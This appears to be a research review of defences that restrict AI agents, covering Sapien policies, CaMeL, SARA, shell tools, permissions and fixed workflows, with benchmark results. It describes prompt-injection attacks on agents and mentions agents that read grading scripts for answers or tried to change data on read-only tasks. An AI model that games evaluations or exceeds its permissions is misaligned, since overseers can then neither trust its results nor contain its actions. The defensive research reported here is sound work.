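Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It writes a policy describing the sequences of tool calls that could accomplish the task, then corrects the draft against a checklist. This model sees no emails, web pages or other material that an attacker could have altered, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email may take over the agent but can't change the policy.

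A policy can put calls in order, offer a choice between them, let them repeat or let two subtasks overlap. It can also save the result of one call and test later calls against it. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a policy in Sapien's notation would look roughly like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(is_amount_received))
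```

The full stop means "then", and `@history` saves the list of transactions under that name. The model also writes each predicate, a short Python function that compares the proposed value with the saved list and returns true or false.

Suppose Priya sent the user £40 last Tuesday and nobody else paid in that week.

1. The agent tries to pay Priya straight away. The harness refuses, because the policy begins with reading the transactions.
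2. The agent reads the transactions, and the harness saves them.
3. An attacker who has taken over the agent makes it propose a payment of £400 to another account. Both tests fail. The harness refuses the payment and tells the agent which test it failed, including the code of the test.
4. The agent proposes £40 to Priya. Both tests pass and the money goes out. The policy permits nothing further, so the agent can't pay twice.

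An allowlist for the same task would contain only the two tools. It would stop the agent from sending emails but would allow the £400 payment, because it doesn't limit amounts or recipients.

Two further features deal with tasks that a model can't fully plan from the request. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy lets the agent fetch the list and leaves a hole for the rules that come after. Once the list arrives, the model fills the hole with rules for the tasks on it. If code can't test a property, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document, the policy can send a single yes-or-no question to another model.

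The policy is only as precise as the request. If two people had sent money last week, the rules above would permit a refund to either, and an attacker could become eligible for one by sending the user a pound. In Claude Code, vague requests are a problem partly because they lead the classifier to block actions the user wanted. In Sapien, they mostly produce loose rules, which reduce usefulness only slightly but give less protection.

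### Success, attacks and time

The team tested Sapien with two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash). For comparison, they also ran the same models with no policy and with an allowlist that a model wrote for each task.

One of their two benchmarks, AgentDojo, has 97 short tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software, with at most 28 tools for each task. Each of the four models completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than without restrictions, and up to two fewer with the allowlist. Since all four did worse with Sapien, it probably does reduce capability, though only slightly.

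The other benchmark, Toolathlon, is harder. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced it with 108 tasks that span 32 applications, take 26.8 turns on average and come with deliberately vague requests. The team ran the full set only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's success rate. On 20 randomly chosen tasks with all four models, Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs and the unrestricted agent in 45, a difference that could easily be chance.

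| | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The AgentDojo figures are ranges over the four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full set.

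The attack figures describe a worst case. The team assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's aim. The unrestricted agent therefore scores zero, even though a good model resists many injections by itself. The protection a user gains in practice depends on how often the model fails to resist them.

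Both kinds of rule did worse on Toolathlon because the team designed its attacks to misuse tools that the task needed. One attack changed a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a file that the agent was supposed to write. The tool and the file were correct and only the content was wrong, which code can't detect. About four fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien on each benchmark were of this kind.

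Sapien's larger drawback is the time it adds. The average Toolathlon task took 131 seconds longer than with no policy, an increase of 24%. Writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, so the rest of the task took about 17 seconds less than it did for the unrestricted agent. On tasks that both agents completed, the agent under Sapien needed 19.9% fewer steps. Most AgentDojo tasks take only three or four turns, so there were few steps to save, and writing the policy made up about two thirds of the total time. For a task that would otherwise take ten seconds, Sapien is therefore worth the delay only if the task is dangerous.

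*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently requires more time and more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

### Why finer rules can cost less

Sapien completed more tasks than the allowlist on the full Toolathlon set, and with two of the four models on AgentDojo, even though an allowlist restricts the tools it includes less than Sapien does.

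Part of the reason is that an allowlist forces an all-or-nothing decision about each tool. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The model writing the allowlist left out the tool for sending email, on the grounds that the request didn't mention sending email and the tool posed a serious risk of leaking data. The list included sending a reply, so the task failed. Sapien could permit the tool for one narrow purpose. It left part of its policy open until it had read the list, then allowed an email to the sender only.

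The team also credits the structure of the Sapien policy, which lays out the expected stages of a task and which the agent can read while it works. On one Toolathlon task, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of turns without a policy but succeeded with Sapien, which kept it on course.

If this second explanation is right, some of the benefit comes from having a plan rather than from the limit. The team could have tested this by showing the agent the policy without enforcing it, but did not. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a second model that guides a customer-service agent through its whole workflow. On 50 airline tasks, this raised the share completed in all four attempts by 16 percentage points over a plain agent. On retail tasks the gain was only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Its leads over two rival safeguards on the airline tasks could also be chance.

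### When the expected route is closed

Most of the tasks Sapien lost failed because the model wrote the rules before seeing the environment. In one case, a rule required the text "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another, the user asked to change a standing order for rent, but the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment, so a check rejected the change. Sometimes the model left out a tool that the agent needed for reading.

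Whether such a mistake ruins the task depends on whether the agent has another permitted way to complete it. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two actions per task, and the agent got past 84% of these blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, it blocked only 54 actions in 388 runs, but the agent followed just 17 of these blocks with a call that the policy allowed. Most of these blocks stopped the action the task depended on, such as changing a payment, which had no substitute. Of the 20 runs with a block, 11 failed.

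Broken tools cause a related problem. Suppose the transaction list in the refund example fails to load. An unrestricted agent might find Priya's payment in an email from the bank and refund it correctly. An agent under the policy can't, because nobody expected the email to matter. A policy may permit thousands of sequences, but all of them are variations on routes the model imagined at the start. This example illustrates the weak form of the claim about method limits. Sapien's small losses show that a model could foresee the working steps for most tasks in these two benchmarks.

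### The freedom that no agent had

Toolathlon normally gives agents a tool that runs any Python code. The Sapien team removed it for every agent, including the one with no policy, because a short program can do almost anything and rules about a tool's arguments can't establish what it will do. For the same reason, Sapien's policies had to name the permitted commands whenever the agent used the terminal. AgentDojo has no such general-purpose tool.

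The 4% loss therefore comes from adding Sapien to an agent that already lacked Python, its most flexible tool. The team says that the missing tool affected only a handful of tasks, but it didn't test the unrestricted agent with Python. The total loss from the restrictions could therefore be larger than 4%, by an unknown amount.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested limits on agents that could still run code. They gave 12 coding agents the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out by typing commands. In the strictest setting, the agents had no administrator rights, could reach only 205 approved internet domains and could change files only in a few folders. These rules were the same for every task, and the agents found out about them only when something failed.

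Every agent's success rate fell under the limits, from a drop of 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Costs also rose for every agent, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, so comparing success rates alone would understate how much the limits affected it.

The rules made seven tasks impossible by forbidding something the task required. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the network and file limits and the stricter lockdown of privileges lowered it by less than two more percentage points.

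The losses were also concentrated in tasks where the strictest rules blocked the benchmark's reference solution. Success on these 32 tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, although the researchers showed that a permitted solution existed. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. The two groups were about equally hard without restrictions.

When a rule blocked one approach, the agents rarely gave up. They looked for workarounds, and the additional failures were mostly runs that hit the time limit or ended with a wrong answer. The researchers individually read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the additional cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code because the agent couldn't install it. A blunt rule about resources at least allows these workarounds. Sapien's rules fit the task much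 better, but they also block any workaround that the model didn't account for.

### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is an earlier and stricter design. A model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data, and the harness runs that program. The data can fill in values, such as Priya's name and the £40, but can't add steps. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and restricts where it may go. *Sapien* explains that a CaMeL program carries out the task itself and follows a fixed structure, while a Sapien policy lets the agent choose among many sequences of steps.

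CaMeL can handle the refund, because a program can read the transactions and pass the right one to the payment tool. It has trouble when the kind of step needed next depends on something the agent reads. For example, a checkout page may require the shopper to log in first, and a program written without that step can't add it.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by keeping the agent to its first plan, which makes Sapien's result there less impressive. The paper's own benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks, each of which requires replanning and contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as the request to log in.

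According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL's own evaluation found that it lowered the success rate by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Other groups measured much larger drops in success. The table shows success rates without attacks, including results from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) and *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Tested by | Model | No defence | CaMeL |
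|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 40.9% |
| AgentDojo | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDojo | Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3% | 29.1% |
| AgentDyn | Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.3% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, larger set | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 25.3% |
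| AgentDyn, larger set | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0% | 49.4% |

All three groups had built rival defences, so they had little reason to get the best possible results from CaMeL. Weak models may also struggle to write a complete program in one go. Model weakness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.8-Flash did very well without a defence and still had the largest loss.

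The results on AgentDyn conflict, since two groups found no successes and a third found many. The third group used 141 tasks instead of 60, and undefended GPT-4o-mini scored 65.0% on them, compared with 46.7% in Xiong and colleagues' test. The larger set may include tasks that an agent can plan from the start. A score of zero on tasks that all require replanning is roughly what we would expect from the design, and it gives little information about how common such tasks are in real use.

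CaMeL almost eliminates successful attacks, which can offset some of the drop in task completion it causes. Under attack on AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 77.9% of its tasks with CaMeL and 57.4% without it, because injections often diverted the undefended agent. In the study's other three settings, the undefended agent completed more tasks even under attack.

Less strict designs also complete fewer AgentDyn tasks if they decide too much in advance. In Li and colleagues' test, Tool Filter, which selects the tools for a task at the start, lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 53.3% to 8.3% because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant until the agent had read something. The Sapien team didn't test its system on AgentDyn, which would be a much harder test of the holes the system leaves for later rules.

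### Rules that take account of what the agent finds

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents a defence called SARA, which leaves the planning to the agent. SARA draws up a contract from the user's request that lists the kinds of effect the user has authorised. Once the agent has read something that suggests an action, SARA checks every later action with real consequences against the contract and the record of successful earlier steps. If the user asks for the quarterly report to go to Alice, the agent may use a file name it found in a search, but it may not send a copy to an address it found inside the report.

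On the larger AgentDyn set with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SARA reduced task success by 11.8 points and attack success by 30.3 points, a loss of 0.39 points of task success for each point of attack success averted. CaMeL reduced them by 29.6 and 30.7 points, a ratio of 0.96. The two ratios can be compared because they cover the same tasks and attacks, but the numbers come from SARA's developers.

The researchers then removed parts of SARA one at a time in tests with GPT-4o-mini. Without the record of earlier steps, the system could no longer verify that a file name came from a legitimate search. With no attackers present, success on AgentDyn fell from 56.0% to 49.2%, and the rate of successful attacks hardly changed. On AgentDojo, where less depends on what the agent finds, removing the record did not reduce success when there were no attackers. With attackers active, it lowered success by ten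 points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn.

Xiong and colleagues found something similar in SecureGARD, which sorts actions into ready, waiting and forbidden. An action is waiting if it requires something the agent lacks but can still obtain, such as confirmation of a recipient's email address before sending a file. When the agent could not recover from a waiting decision, its success on AgentDojo fell by 8.3 points, and successful attacks stayed at zero.

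A more precise rule can thus preserve more capability without weakening protection, as long as the extra precision separates good actions from bad ones. Loosening a rule that already does this weakens protection. When the SARA researchers stopped their system from rejecting calls over individual details, such as the recipient of a message, task success on AgentDyn rose by 3.1 points, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 2.7%.

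### Sensitivity labels that spread

CaMeL tracks values using a form of information-flow control, which attaches a label to sensitive data and restricts what a system may do with anything derived from it. Developers can often trace exactly which input affected which output in ordinary software, but they can't easily do this with a language model. A cautious system therefore assumes that everything the model has read may affect everything it later produces. Labels then accumulate and never disappear, a problem called label creep.

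Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and in the fifth it reads a payroll file. That call and every later one carry the high-sensitivity label, including the one that emails the lunch menu to a caterer, so 16 of the 20 calls (80%) are labeled. If a separate agent reads the payroll file, makes only three of the 20 calls and passes nothing on, at most 15% carry the label.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far such arrangements can help. They simulated groups of agents working on thousands of randomly generated tasks, and measured utility loss as

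$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{tool calls with a high-sensitivity label}}{\text{all tool calls}}.$$

Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to each other, because any agent that relays data also picks up its label. In a task of 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive, the loss was about five points higher when messages went through a central agent than when agents were directly connected. Spreading the work over more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents both reduced the loss. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

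These simulations didn't use a language model or measure task success. A labelled call is one that a policy might block. If the policy lets payroll data go to the caterer, the label doesn't affect the task, but a single blocked call can make a task fail even if 19 others went through. The loss of 80% in the example therefore doesn't mean that the agent fails 80% of its tasks, and the study's results can't be compared with the success rates for Sapien or CaMeL.

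Even with ideal connections, labels kept spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove them. For example, an agent might read the payroll file only to count the staff and order lunch for them. The count doesn't reveal anyone's salary, so a rule could remove its label and let the agent send it to the caterer. But someone would first have to specify which results are harmless, and an attacker would then try to leak a salary by disguising it as the number of lunches.

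## Special-purpose tools or a general shell: Vercel's data agent

The Sapien team took the Python tool away from every agent it tested, so its results can't show how much a general-purpose tool helps. Other developers have compared agents that have such a tool with agents that have special-purpose ones, including Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells software for building AI products. In December 2025, Vercel reported that its data agent worked better after the company removed most of the agent's tools.

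### One tool, many methods

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and runs them. Bash is a common one. An agent with a shell has only one tool, but that tool gives it access to many small programs, which it can combine. For example, this command counts the files in a folder that mention refunds:

```
grep -rl "refund" definitions/ | wc -l
```

`grep` lists the matching files, and the vertical bar passes the list to `wc`, which counts them. Nobody had to build a tool for counting files that mention refunds. With 100 such programs there are 10,000 ways to feed one into another, and an agent can usually write its own programs too. Replacing 17 special-purpose tools with a shell therefore gives the agent fewer tools but far more methods.

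### What Vercel changed

Vercel's agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data. An employee asks on Slack, and d0 writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, runs it and reports the result. To write the query, it needs information about which tables hold the relevant data and how they are related. Vercel keeps that information in a semantic layer, a set of files that define each measure, each column and the links between tables.

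Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* lists the old version's 17 tools, including SearchSchema, JoinPathFinder, SyntaxValidator and GenerateAnalysisPlan. Vercel had also written long instructions for the model and code to select the parts of the semantic layer that seemed relevant to each question.

The new version has two tools. One runs shell commands in a sandbox that contains the semantic layer, and the other runs SQL queries. In Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst Agent*, a public template with the same design, the agent opens the catalogue of tables, searches the files for relevant terms, writes a query from what it finds and runs it.

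The old version already had the SQL tool. Judging by their names, most of the tools Vercel removed helped the agent look things up, plan or check its work. The redesign therefore gave the agent more freedom in how it found out what the data meant, but it probably didn't expand what the agent could do to the data.

| | 17 tools | Shell and SQL tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
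| Average time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

### Five questions

The agent answered one more question correctly, out of five. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would answer all five correctly in about a third of such tests ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) wrongly calls the improvement statistically significant.

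The savings in time and tokens are more convincing. On the hardest question, the old agent ran for 724 seconds and failed, while the new one succeeded in 141 seconds. If the averages cover all five questions, the other four took about 163 seconds each before the change and 62 seconds after it, so the speedup doesn't depend on the hardest one. The step averages are harder to trust, because the old agent took 100 steps on the hardest question alone, but an average of 12 over five questions totals only 60.

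Even a larger test could not have shown that the tools were responsible, because Vercel also changed the agent's instructions and how it got its context. The old agent saw extracts that code had selected for it, while the new one could read the original files. Giving the old agent those files without changing its tools would have separated the effect of the context from that of the tools. ZenML suggests that a newer model may also have helped, but Qu's code listings show Claude Opus 4.5 for both versions.

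GitHub at first had the opposite experience when it moved its code-reviewing agent from purpose-built tools to general command-line ones. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that the reviews deteriorated until GitHub changed the workflow around the tools. GitHub says the final version made reviews cheaper. General tools may therefore need different instructions before they help.

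Vercel's result also depended on good files. According to ZenML, the company said the approach "only worked because our semantic layer was already good documentation". Vercel also sells the sandbox and software kit that the new version uses, so it had a commercial reason to publish a success. Still, it seems to have stood by the design, since it made the same change to an agent that summarises sales calls. The cost per call fell from about $1.00 to $0.25, according to Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*.

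### Braintrust's test

Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI products, tested the idea on issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests from GitHub. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) describes three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that answered the same questions. One queried a database with SQL, another used a shell to search the same data in files, and the third had only basic tools for searching and reading those files.

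| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 s |
| Basic file tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 s |

SQL won because it suits questions about structured records. One of the questions was how many open issues mention "security". In SQL, that takes a query along these lines:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM issues
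WHERE state = 'open' AND body LIKE '%security%';
```

With SQL, the agent describes the result it wants and the database finds it. With a shell, the agent has to learn how the files are organized, search up to 68,000 of them and avoid counting closed issues. A harder task was to find bugs that somebody later claimed to have fixed in a pull request. SQL has a standard operation for linking two kinds of record, but the shell agent had to link them itself.

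The test was also unfair to the shell agent at first. Some simple commands timed out because the shell software, just-bash, checked every file too slowly, and five of the expected answers were wrong. The gap narrowed after Braintrust and Vercel corrected these faults, though Goyal gives no new scores for the shell agent. Just-bash was also not a full shell, because it interprets shell commands itself and doesn't run arbitrary programs (InfoQ, 2026). With a full shell, the agent might have loaded the files into its own database and queried that.

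Braintrust then gave an agent both SQL and the shell. The agent answered with SQL, then searched the files to check the result. Goyal says this agent consistently scored 100%, while the SQL agent occasionally made mistakes, but the combined agent used about twice as many tokens. The check is useful because the two methods can fail in different ways. If a query finds 412 matching issues and a file search finds 413, either the query is wrong or a record is missing from the database. Braintrust found a loading fault that had made some counts off by one.

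This result is compatible with Vercel's, because Vercel's new agent also has both a shell and SQL, and uses SQL for the data itself. SQL is narrow only in that it can't reach anything outside the database. Within the database, an agent can use it to run almost any query, whereas a tool like JoinPathFinder has one fixed function. Braintrust's test is therefore good evidence against using a shell for every job, but it gives little support to the small tools that Vercel removed.

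### Larger comparisons

Studies with hundreds of tasks mostly favour the shell over a catalogue of special-purpose tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested two models on 654 office tasks. Of these, 174 came from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The models had a tool catalogue, a shell, or both. The catalogue held 60 tools for TheAgentCompany and 20 for APEX-Agents. In another setup, the models could write programs that acted only through the catalogue. The scores below include partial credit.

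| Available tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs limited to the catalogue | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and catalogue | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The shell scored 22 to 25 points higher than the catalogue on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 points higher on APEX-Agents, and it used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Software engineering benefited most and corporate law least. This fits the weak form of the claim about method limits, since legal analysis depends less on finding a workable sequence of actions. On APEX-Agents, the shell scored higher than the catalogue in 220 of 960 comparisons, lower in 144, and tied in the rest.

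Being able to write code clearly helped in only one of the four cases when programs were limited to the catalogue. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) also kept the tools the same and changed only how models called them. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well writing the calls as Python code as they did using the usual structured format. The other three, all older OpenAI models, did 20 to 27 points worse because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. Newer models can therefore use code well, but most of the shell's advantage in Mak and colleagues' study must come from what it can reach or do beyond the catalogue.

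Some of what a shell can reach should be off limits to agents. While preparing the experiment, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. Otherwise, the shell's score would have been higher but less meaningful.

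### A general tool without a shell

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a shell from the effect of the general access it provides. It compares four agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. One agent had ready-made tools for each platform, another had a shell, and a third used a web browser. The fourth had only one tool, which could send any request to the platform's programming interface, the channel through which other software reads and changes the platform's records.

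| Agent | Success, Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Success, Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Shell | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general request tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

Removing the shell therefore did not lower the agent's success rate, as long as the agent kept a general way to reach the platform. It also cut the cost per task by at least 73%. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because some limits remove only methods the agent doesn't need. However, the tasks were simple, and most took only a few requests. A shell would probably matter more for changing hundreds of records or processing large files.

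The ready-made tools did badly partly because 285 of the tasks were impossible with them. In one, the agent had to order an iPad and found it in the catalogue, but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. On the 444 tasks that the ready-made tools could handle in principle, the shell's lead with Sonnet 4.6 shrank from 40 points to 21. Much of the remaining difference came from tools that exposed only some of the fields a task required.

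Bechard and colleagues used public tool sets without improving them, so a more complete set would have done better. The number of tools was a poor guide to quality. Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 11.5% with 83 narrow tools for the platform ServiceNow and 55.6% with seven general ones for ERPNext.

The general shell helped weaker models less. Its lead over the ready-made tools was about 23 points for two smaller open-weight models, compared with 35 to 40 for the four leading models. A weaker model has more trouble working out how to use an unfamiliar platform, and ready-made tools remove some of that difficulty.

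ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user. The browser agents did this with two clicks in 95% of attempts, but the shell agents never succeeded because none of them discovered how to reproduce the browser's session.

### The price of a long tool list

Every tool comes with a description that the model has to read. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. A shell needs much less explanation, because models have seen many shell commands in training.

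*ComplexMCP* (2026) added irrelevant tools to the lists given to four models, and several of the models completed fewer tasks as a result. GitHub reported a similar effect after November 2025, when it cut the default tools in its Copilot coding assistant from 40 to 13 and introduced a system for selecting from the rest. It said that success on coding benchmarks rose by two to five percentage points and that responses arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

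Newer models seem to cope better with long lists of tools. When Patel and colleagues increased the number of tool descriptions to 128, accuracy with ordinary tool calls fell by only 2.3% on average. In Mak and colleagues' study, adding the catalogue to the shell made no detectable difference to the scores, but on TheAgentCompany it raised the cost by more than doubling the tokens Opus 4.8 used, from 264,000 to 569,000 per task.

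### Tools and permissions

"Fewer tools" can mean a shorter list of tools, more general tools or fewer permissions. These can change separately and have different effects.

| Change | Number of tools | Generality | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's redesign | 17 to 2 | Much greater | Read-only access to company data in the new version |
| Copilot's new defaults | 40 to 13 | Little changed | Not the purpose of the change |
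| Bechard and colleagues' request tool on ServiceNow | 83 to 1 | Much greater | Set by the agent's login |

A shorter list of tools saves tokens and can prevent confusion. More general tools let an agent handle tasks that nobody planned for. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, not on how many tools it has. An agent whose only tool deletes customer records can do much more harm than one with a shell in an empty sandbox. Vercel says d0 queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema, so a badly chosen query may give a wrong answer but shouldn't alter the data.

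People confuse generality with permission partly because the two often come together. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line tools grant full capability by default, while tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, expose only the operations that someone has declared. A developer can change that default with a read-only login, which limits every command. Bechard and colleagues argue for restricting the agent's login rather than its list of commands, because a single permitted command for sending web requests gives the agent access to the whole platform.

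Narrow tools also don't guarantee narrow permissions. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with ready-made tools couldn't get the data it needed, so it used one of them to create a script that ran on the server with all the rights of the agent's login. The script was harder to audit than an ordinary request for the same data.

A login is a less precise control than task-specific rules on tool calls, but it can remove permissions without hindering the task. Some of Bechard and colleagues' tasks only required agents to look up information. On these, the shell agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for the agents with ready-made tools. In one task, the agent only had to read an access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. A read-only login would have blocked these changes while letting the agents keep the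 shell.

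## Fixed workflows in deployed agents

Vercel improved its data agent by letting it choose its own steps. Many organisations instead set the steps in advance and have people check the work often, and they still find the agent worth running. This is the main evidence against the view that agents are useful mostly because they can choose their own methods.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow. Of the survey respondents, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and 60 of these reported how long their agent ran by itself. Among those 60, 68% said it took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it took fewer than five.

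A fixed workflow takes away an agent's choice of what to do next, but a step limit does not. An agent that must stop after ten steps may still choose all ten, while some of the workflows set more than 20 subtasks in advance.

### An insurance approval in three steps

One of the 20 agents helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Suppose a doctor orders a knee scan:

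1. The agent looks up the patient's plan and finds that it pays for a scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy.
2. It reads the patient's notes and finds a record of seven weeks.
3. It looks for reasons the insurer might refuse, and notices that the physiotherapist never signed the report.

A second model then scores how confident it is in the result. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others.

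In this example, the team knew the steps, but an ordinary program would struggle to judge from a doctor's notes whether a scan is necessary. The agent is useful because it can carry out each step, and it can still do so when the order is fixed. The abstract argument for letting agents choose their methods misses this because it depends on the assumption that an ordinary program could run any steps people can write out.

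The fixed order makes the agent less capable when a case departs from the usual pattern. If the notes show that the patient changed insurers last month, the coverage lookup was wrong, and the agent can repeat it only if the developers allowed for that. An agent that could choose its own steps could look up the new plan. The size of the loss depends on how often such cases occur.

The workflow also limits the agent's goals, because the agent only handles approvals. Its success therefore can't show whether limiting goals or limiting methods reduces capability more.

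### Did the teams give up capability?

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". They have good evidence that the choice was deliberate. Teams said they limited steps because of complex problems, unpredictable planning and delays. Of the 29 practitioners who ranked their challenges, 11 put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Prototypes and research systems also ran for more steps than deployed ones, but that comparison adds only 29 systems and follows none of them from prototype to deployment.

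The evidence that teams traded away capability is weaker. The researchers recorded what teams had built but did not test the same agent with and without its workflow, so they couldn't tell whether a freer version would have done more. Most teams probably didn't know either, since 15 of the 20 had no benchmark for their agent. A fixed workflow may even help a fallible agent complete more work.

Unreliable agents need frequent checks because the chance of an error grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete ten steps without an error in 74% of runs, but 50 steps in only 22%. With 99.9% reliability per step, those figures rise to 99% and 95%. The true figures would differ because real agents correct some of their own mistakes. Still, a check every ten steps gives a person the chance to catch an error before the agent builds further on it.

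A fixed workflow can also make checking faster, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose a nurse needs 30 minutes to prepare an approval request by hand, or 3,000 minutes for 100 requests. An agent with a fixed workflow completes 80, and the nurse checks each in four minutes because the evidence is always in the same place. An agent without a fixed workflow completes 90, but each check takes eight minutes because the nurse first has to work out what the agent did. If the nurse prepares the remaining requests by hand, the total is 920 minutes with the fixed workflow and 1,020 without it.

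| Nurse's total time | Fixed workflow | Free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every completed request | 920 minutes | 1,020 minutes |
| Checks one completed request in ten | 632 minutes | 372 minutes |

The less capable agent saves more time as long as the nurse checks everything. The unrestricted agent becomes the better choice once it is reliable enough for spot checks. That reliability was hard to achieve in 2025, when 74% of the surveyed practitioners who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check whether outputs were correct.

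### Weak models, routine work or an unusual sample

The limits may simply reflect how capable models were in 2025. Ten of the interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3 as their model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Sonnet 4 at 64.9% with a very simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% with the same harness by September 2026. The failure rate fell from 35% to 3%, so a workflow that made sense in 2025 might no longer be necessary.

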